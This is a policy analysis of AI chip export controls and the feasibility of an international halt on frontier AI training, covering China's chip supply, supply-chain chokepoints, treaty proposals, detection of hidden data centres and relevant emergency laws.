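Supporters of the controls can point to China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's output depends on a shrinking stock of Korean HBM, and Chinese manufacturers won't be able to replace it in the same quantity for a year or two. Prices also suggest that Chinese chips are a poor substitute for Nvidia's. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

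Critics point to Chinese chipmakers' growing sales. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Cambricon's revenue grew more than fivefold in 2025, the year the United States banned the H20, and it gained four large new customers. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to its V4 model, released in April, and worked with Huawei's engineers to make it run well on Ascend chips. Each developer that adapts its models to Ascend makes Huawei's software more useful to later developers.

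Critics and supporters of the controls are partly talking about different bans. Bans on finished chips such as the H20 give Huawei customers, while bans on HBM and chipmaking machines take away what Huawei needs to supply them. The critics' evidence therefore counts mainly against chip bans, and the supporters' evidence mainly favours input bans. It is quite possible that chip bans help Chinese chipmakers but input bans hurt them more.

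The case against chip bans is weaker for 2026 than the sales figures suggest. Washington allowed H200 sales from January, but Beijing kept most of them out, so Huawei owes much of this year's protected market to its own government. Beijing had also made chips a national priority in its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, before the American controls of October 2022. Huawei can't fill the orders it already has, and it raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components, according to Inc. Russia. More customers could bring in money to invest without increasing its supply of HBM this year.

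Two results would help settle the argument. If Huawei made several million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI's forecast of about 1 million would be badly wrong, and the controls on inputs would have failed to hold China back for long. Laboratories could check where the memory came from by taking chips apart, as they did with the 910C. If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong and Huawei's orders and investment then fell sharply, that would support the claim that keeping Nvidia out had helped Huawei.

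It also matters whether a leading Chinese developer trains a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips. The leading Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia hardware and use Chinese chips to serve users. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, equal to half of Epoch AI's estimate for this year's production of that chip.

### What a halt would need from Beijing

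If foreign governments cut off every input they control, China's production of AI chips would fall, but not at once. Chips already in the factories would still be finished over the following months. JPMorgan estimates that a Huawei Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished processor, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. SMIC's machines would run until parts and photoresist ran short, and Huawei could still make the 950PR with Chinese memory.

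Such a cut-off would also not affect chips already installed. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that about 1.8 million H100-equivalents are in China, counting legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic ones. OpenAI alone was using roughly that many at the end of 2025.

Beijing could stop new production with very few orders. SMIC makes the logic dies for both Huawei and Cambricon, and CXMT makes most of the Chinese HBM. Huawei is adding its own factories, which the orders would also have to cover. An order to stop using the chips would have to reach a few large cloud companies and developers, the smaller data centres, and whoever holds the smuggled chips. Beijing has shown that it can change what these companies buy within weeks, but an order to stop training would cost them much more than an order to buy from Huawei.

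Other countries would want proof, and outsiders currently disagree about how many chips China makes. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascends, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate, though the department may have been counting only chips made entirely in China. A treaty would need inspectors at SMIC and CXMT as much as at TSMC and SK Hynix.

Beijing has reasons to consider a halt in chip production if it applied to every country. According to Epoch AI's figures, a one-year halt would remove about 26 times as much new computing capacity from Nvidia's output as from Huawei's, so the American lead would stop growing. But the United States would keep its existing lead, and China would have to suspend an industry it regards as vital to its security. China would probably ask for an end to export controls in return, which American supporters of those controls would resist.

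No senior Chinese official appears to have publicly proposed or accepted a halt to chip production or AI training, though officials have spoken more generally about cooperation. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can safely accelerate without working brakes. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and complained about limits on the supply of chips.

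Chinese officials' recent statements about chips have mostly been protests. In November they warned Washington that more controls would disrupt global supply chains, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. After the rule on remote access, the Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. These are objections to restrictions one country imposes on another, so they don't show how Beijing would respond to an offer in which the United States stopped too.

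## Who could stop what, and how quickly

How quickly a halt takes effect depends on who receives the order. The times in this table run from the day of the order until training stops or fewer chips reach buyers, assuming every firm in the row obeys.

| Actor | Firms | Governments with a hold on them | What would stop | Time until felt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software suppliers | 3 | United States, Germany | New chip designs | About two years | Finished designs stay in production |
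| Chip designers | 4 large American ones, plus Broadcom | United States | Orders and deliveries | Days for deliveries, about four months for orders | Export law doesn't cover domestic sales |
| Machine makers | 5 main ones | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Factory expansion, and production too if servicing ends | Years, or months without parts and servicing | Installed machines keep running |
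| Photoresist makers | 4 main ones | Japan | All leading-edge chips | Months | Phones and computers suffer too |
| Foundries | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | New logic dies | About four months | Chips already in production |
| Memory makers | 3 | South Korea, United States | New HBM | Two months or more | Designers' stocks |
| Packaging plants | TSMC and 3 others | Taiwan, United States | New finished chips | About two months | Finished dies pile up, ready for later |
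| Server makers and distributors | Dozens | Taiwan, United States, buyers' countries | Deliveries | Days | Smuggling and resale |
| Data-centre owners | 5 with 71% of capacity, dozens with the rest | The country where the building stands | Use of installed chips | Minutes to hours | Small or hidden sites |
| AI developers | 5 leading ones outside China, several in China | United States, China | Training runs | Minutes | Owners can rent the idle chips to others |
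| Chinese chipmakers | SMIC, CXMT, Huawei | China | Chinese-made chips | Up to eight months | Only Beijing can order it |

The 71% is Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025. Most of these governments would need new laws to order a complete stop, because their existing powers mainly cover exports.

### How many chips would still arrive

Chips that have already passed the halted step can still ship. Epoch AI's lags, about 16 weeks to shipment for logic dies and 8 for packaging, give a rough figure for how many:

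capacity still to ship = quarterly shipments × weeks from the halted step to shipment ÷ 13

In late 2025 the industry shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter. If TSMC and its rivals had stopped making logic dies then, about 5.5 million more would have shipped (4.5 million × 16 weeks ÷ 13 weeks). If packaging had stopped instead, about 2.8 million more would have shipped. At the autumn 2026 rate of roughly 9 million a quarter, both figures double.

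Neither order affects installed chips. The usual total of 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 counts chips sold, and Epoch AI puts the number running at about 16 million, assuming a quarter passes between sale and operation. If sales have since kept to the trend of 2.5-fold growth a year, about 42 million had been sold by the end of September 2026 and about 33 million were running. This table shows the effect of an order given on that date, in H100-equivalents:

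| Order | Would still ship | Could eventually run |
|---|---|---|
| Make no more logic dies | 11 million | 53 million |
| Package no more chips | 5.5 million | 47 million |
| Deliver nothing to data centres | None | 38 million |
| Stop training on installed chips | Not affected | 33 million already running, but not for training |

The delivery figure leaves out about 4 million H100-equivalents in assembly, storage or transit. It includes nearly 5 million that had reached data centres but were not yet running.

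If only logic dies were halted, running capacity would still grow by about 60% before levelling off. Halting deliveries would limit that growth to about 15%, if officials managed to freeze everything in transit.

These figures are too low because they assume constant output. If shipments kept growing at the recent rate, about 15% more capacity would still ship after a halt to logic dies, and 7% more after a halt to packaging. A wafer also spends three to four months in the foundry, so its processing may start 20 weeks or more before the chip ships. Four extra weeks between that start and shipment would add almost 3 million H100-equivalents.

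The growth trend is uncertain too. Epoch AI finds that growth in quarterly additions slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also finds signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant.

### Whom the treaty proposals would bind

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run above 10²².

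The draft puts its heaviest duties on chip owners. Within 120 days, every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be at a declared site open to inspectors. One Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs is about ten times that limit. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. They would keep ownership, give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and treat broken chips as working until officials had overseen their destruction.

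Under the draft treaty, chipmakers could keep operating under supervision. Inspectors would track memory, logic dies and finished chips until a declared site installed them, and any plant whose output they couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's council could also cap annual output. Members could normally sell each other chips, but they would need the council's consent to sell chipmaking machines, because a country could use them to build up its factories and then leave the treaty.

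Al Ramiah and colleagues, who proposed the "pause button" in 2025, put more of the burden on chipmakers. Governments would set production quotas, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled medicines. Makers of machines and components would declare what they sell and to whom, chipmakers would report their output to a global registry, and cloud companies would check large customers.

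Quotas would slow the growth in capacity but not stop training on existing chips. To stop that training, the paper relies partly on licences that limit how much work a chip can do. According to the paper, a firmware version of these licences could be ready within a year, but its resistance to tampering would be low.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these two proposals with six others. Koopmanschap also worked on the pause-button paper. The comparison assesses whether each proposal would keep new chips under control, find existing ones and prevent misuse of chips known to inspectors. Of the 34 kinds of measure it lists, 11 cover new chips, 8 would help find hidden ones and 15 address misuse at known sites. Only these two proposals include production caps, and only the draft treaty would gather chips into monitored sites. By the comparison's count, the pause-button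 paper has no measures for finding hidden data centres, although that paper does mention surprise inspections for hidden chips.

The proposals also set very different limits on training. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both prohibit runs above 10²⁷ operations. The limit determines how dangerous a hidden site is, as this table shows for chips running at half their peak 8-bit speed:

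| Proposal | Prohibited above | Time to reach the limit with 100,000 H100-equivalents | With 10,000 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |

A low limit on training computation leaves a wider safety margin below dangerous models, but much smaller sites can break it. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would have to find a secret cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents within 12 days after it starts work. Under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, they could almost ignore a cluster of that size, but developers could lawfully train models with about 50 times GPT-4's computation.

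### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden capacity is the first thing to escape control as the amount of computing power needed for a violation falls. They start from Epoch AI's records, which trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. They estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search, but this is a guess. (They write "chips", but the numbers appear to be H100-equivalents, since the Chinese share matches Epoch AI's figure for computing capacity.)

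Far fewer chips can be traced to a building. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total. It was looking for the largest sites, so a government with access to sales records, building permits and electricity bills should do much better. Still, an inspector who knows that a company owns 50,000 chips would need to find out where they are.

Satellites can detect large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

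At a tenth of that size, a data centre can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In a test, one program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, so 10 megawatts is only a rough boundary.

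The boundary also depends on power rather than computing capacity. Epoch AI says a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips. By that rule, 10 megawatts could supply roughly 7,000 H100s, or 5,000 B200s, which have the computing capacity of about 11,000 H100s. As chips become more efficient, a site too small for satellites to recognise can hold more computing capacity.

Electricity records also can't reliably identify AI data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw a similarly high, steady load day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit all the sites above 10 megawatts within months. Visiting all those above 0.1 megawatts would take a far larger inspectorate, and that estimate counts only buildings already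 labelled as data centres.

Sites are even harder to find when their owners try to hide them. The two authors think that even concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. The median estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 66 sites of 10,000 each.

Scher and colleagues expect people to reveal many hidden sites. A data centre needs technicians, electricians and suppliers, and some of them may talk, especially if the public is worried enough about AI to support a treaty. Their draft treaty also provides for sales audits, rewards for owners who come forward, and undercover operations against smugglers.

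The timetable for monitoring the treaty is ambitious. Inspectors would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Finding all clusters above 16 would take two years, even though the treaty text gives owners only 120 days to declare them. During those two years, a hidden cluster of just under 100 H100-equivalents could complete several prohibited runs, each taking about four months.

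### Emergency powers in American law

Export licences can't stop an American company from training a model in the United States. Two older federal laws might, though Congress wrote neither for this purpose.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. The transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president could probably use this law to stop an American cloud company from renting chips to a foreign developer. The law would be a poor basis for stopping Google from training its own model on its own chips, because the government would first have to identify a foreign interest in them.

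The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies more directly to domestic companies. It allows the president to make companies fill defence orders first and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide steel, copper and aluminium between military and civilian users. The president can control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption.

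AI chips are scarce, so a president could try to allocate them away from large training runs. A court might be more willing to accept an order that gave the chips to military or medical work than one that left them idle, since the Act is meant to secure supplies. The Act also protects companies from damages claims for obeying an order, which would matter to a cloud company that had to break contracts to comply. Its main powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

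In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A reporting duty is much milder than a halt, and no court ruled on whether the Act allowed the reporting duty.

The Supreme Court has limited what a president can do alone. In 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. If a president halted training by decree, cloud companies would rely on that case and could ask a judge to suspend the order immediately.

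Congress could pass a law to impose a halt, but the government might have to pay chip owners. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and Scher and colleagues suggest a halt could work this way. At Nvidia's price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200, an H100-equivalent costs about $13,000 to $18,000. If 72% of the 33 million H100-equivalents running in September 2026 were in the United States, buying them new would cost roughly $310 billion to $420 billion. Used chips are worth less, and a ban on large training runs would leave owners free to use them for other things, so the government could argue that it owed much less or nothing.

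### The Dutch order to Nexperia

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked an emergency law against Nexperia, a chip company in Nijmegen. No minister had used the law, the Goods Availability Act of 1952, before. Nexperia belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company, and Karremans feared that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe. The order let him block or reverse the company's decisions for up to a year while its factories kept running. Separately, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put nearly all the shares under temporary management.

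On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but had about 70% of them packaged in China. Its chips are simple and cheap, but a car may need hundreds of them. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and other carmakers warned they might have to do the same. China began allowing civilian exports again in November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it.

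The Dutch government gained control over a company's decisions in a day without owning it. However, the Act is meant to keep essential goods available, so it would be an awkward basis for ordering ASML to stop production. Export licences would suit that purpose better.

China was able to retaliate because an important step took place on its territory. Most packaging of Nvidia's chips happens in Taiwan, so China has no such control over it, but it could restrict other goods, such as rare earths. A government planning a halt without China's agreement would need to know which Chinese supplies its own industries couldn't replace.

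### Training with less computing power

A limit on chips becomes less effective as developers learn to get the same results with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. The building needed today is usually recognisable by satellite, but the one needed in four years probably would not be. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the computation needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold reduction, according to the same research.

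Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given standard with less computation. This would keep the rule up to date, but inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban research on much more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, and on training spread across many small sites. They think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers.

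Without limits on research, a halt enforced through chip controls might work against hidden projects for only a few years. Research progress would probably slow somewhat during a halt, since researchers test new methods on the same chips, but nobody knows by how much. A research ban would be harder to verify than a chip count.

Running existing models is a newer problem. The draft treaty mainly restricts training because its drafters thought, in August 2025, that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up AI development much. That judgement is now out of date. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude led about a quarter of the work on building its next models (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). If models can do AI research, a halt would also need rules on what they may be used for, and an inspector can't tell from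 a chip's power draw whether it is being used to answer a student's question or design an algorithm.

### A cheap halt is easier to break

Stopping chip production would badly hurt Taiwan and South Korea, and switching off installed chips would end services that many people use. The draft treaty would avoid much of this harm by letting companies keep making chips and running existing models. Its technical body could also permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

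Monitoring chips instead of destroying them is risky because a country that broke the agreement would have its chips ready. A million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 12 days, and continued chip production would shorten that time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves other governments little time to respond. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They still prefer monitoring, because they think it can work and don't want to lose the benefits of existing AI.

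A possible compromise is a production cap that would let owners replace worn-out chips without letting total capacity grow much. TSMC and SK Hynix would still lose most of their AI business, since nearly all their current AI sales add capacity.

### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the leading Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped and everyone else continued, they expected the next country to catch up within a couple of years. Both estimates are guesses, and neither includes the additional time it would take to build superintelligence.

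Koopmanschap and Barten propose a treaty that would deny non-members chips and chipmaking machines. They expect this to work at first, because no country outside the main producers could soon build a leading-edge supply chain. They also think secret factories for frontier chips are infeasible today. Non-members could still rent chips abroad under supervision, unless members decided to ban that too.

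A country that already had chips would be harder to stop. Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work. Under the draft, a country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and either give up its large clusters and chipmaking machines or make them unusable. A government determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. The draft acknowledges that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

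An agreement that includes both the United States and China would reduce the danger of retaliation, but each would suspect the other of hiding chips. The draft therefore lets both run their own intelligence operations alongside joint inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about known sites and new production, but their view depends on the two countries being able to check each other's enforcement, and they don't examine how that would work.

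### Governments that don't want to stop

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They expect this to change if leaders come to share their view of the danger. A reader who thinks the danger is small has little reason to accept the treaty's drawbacks, and better inspection methods won't settle that disagreement.

Industry leaders have recently become more willing to discuss the speed of AI development. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow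 pace of AI development*. Both men's companies had paused some of their work that summer. But a slowdown agreed among companies is much milder than a compulsory halt, and neither man asked governments to stop chip production.

President Trump has rejected even a slowdown. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and days later he promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. He did sign a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors.

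The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. On 25 September Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement calls it simply an AI dialogue. Neither government has said it will discuss limits on chips or training.

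The staged plan for the draft treaty starts with smaller steps. The two countries would first make a joint declaration, begin tracking chips and share limited information about them. A government could take these steps without accepting that a halt will ever be necessary, since a chip registry also helps to catch smugglers.
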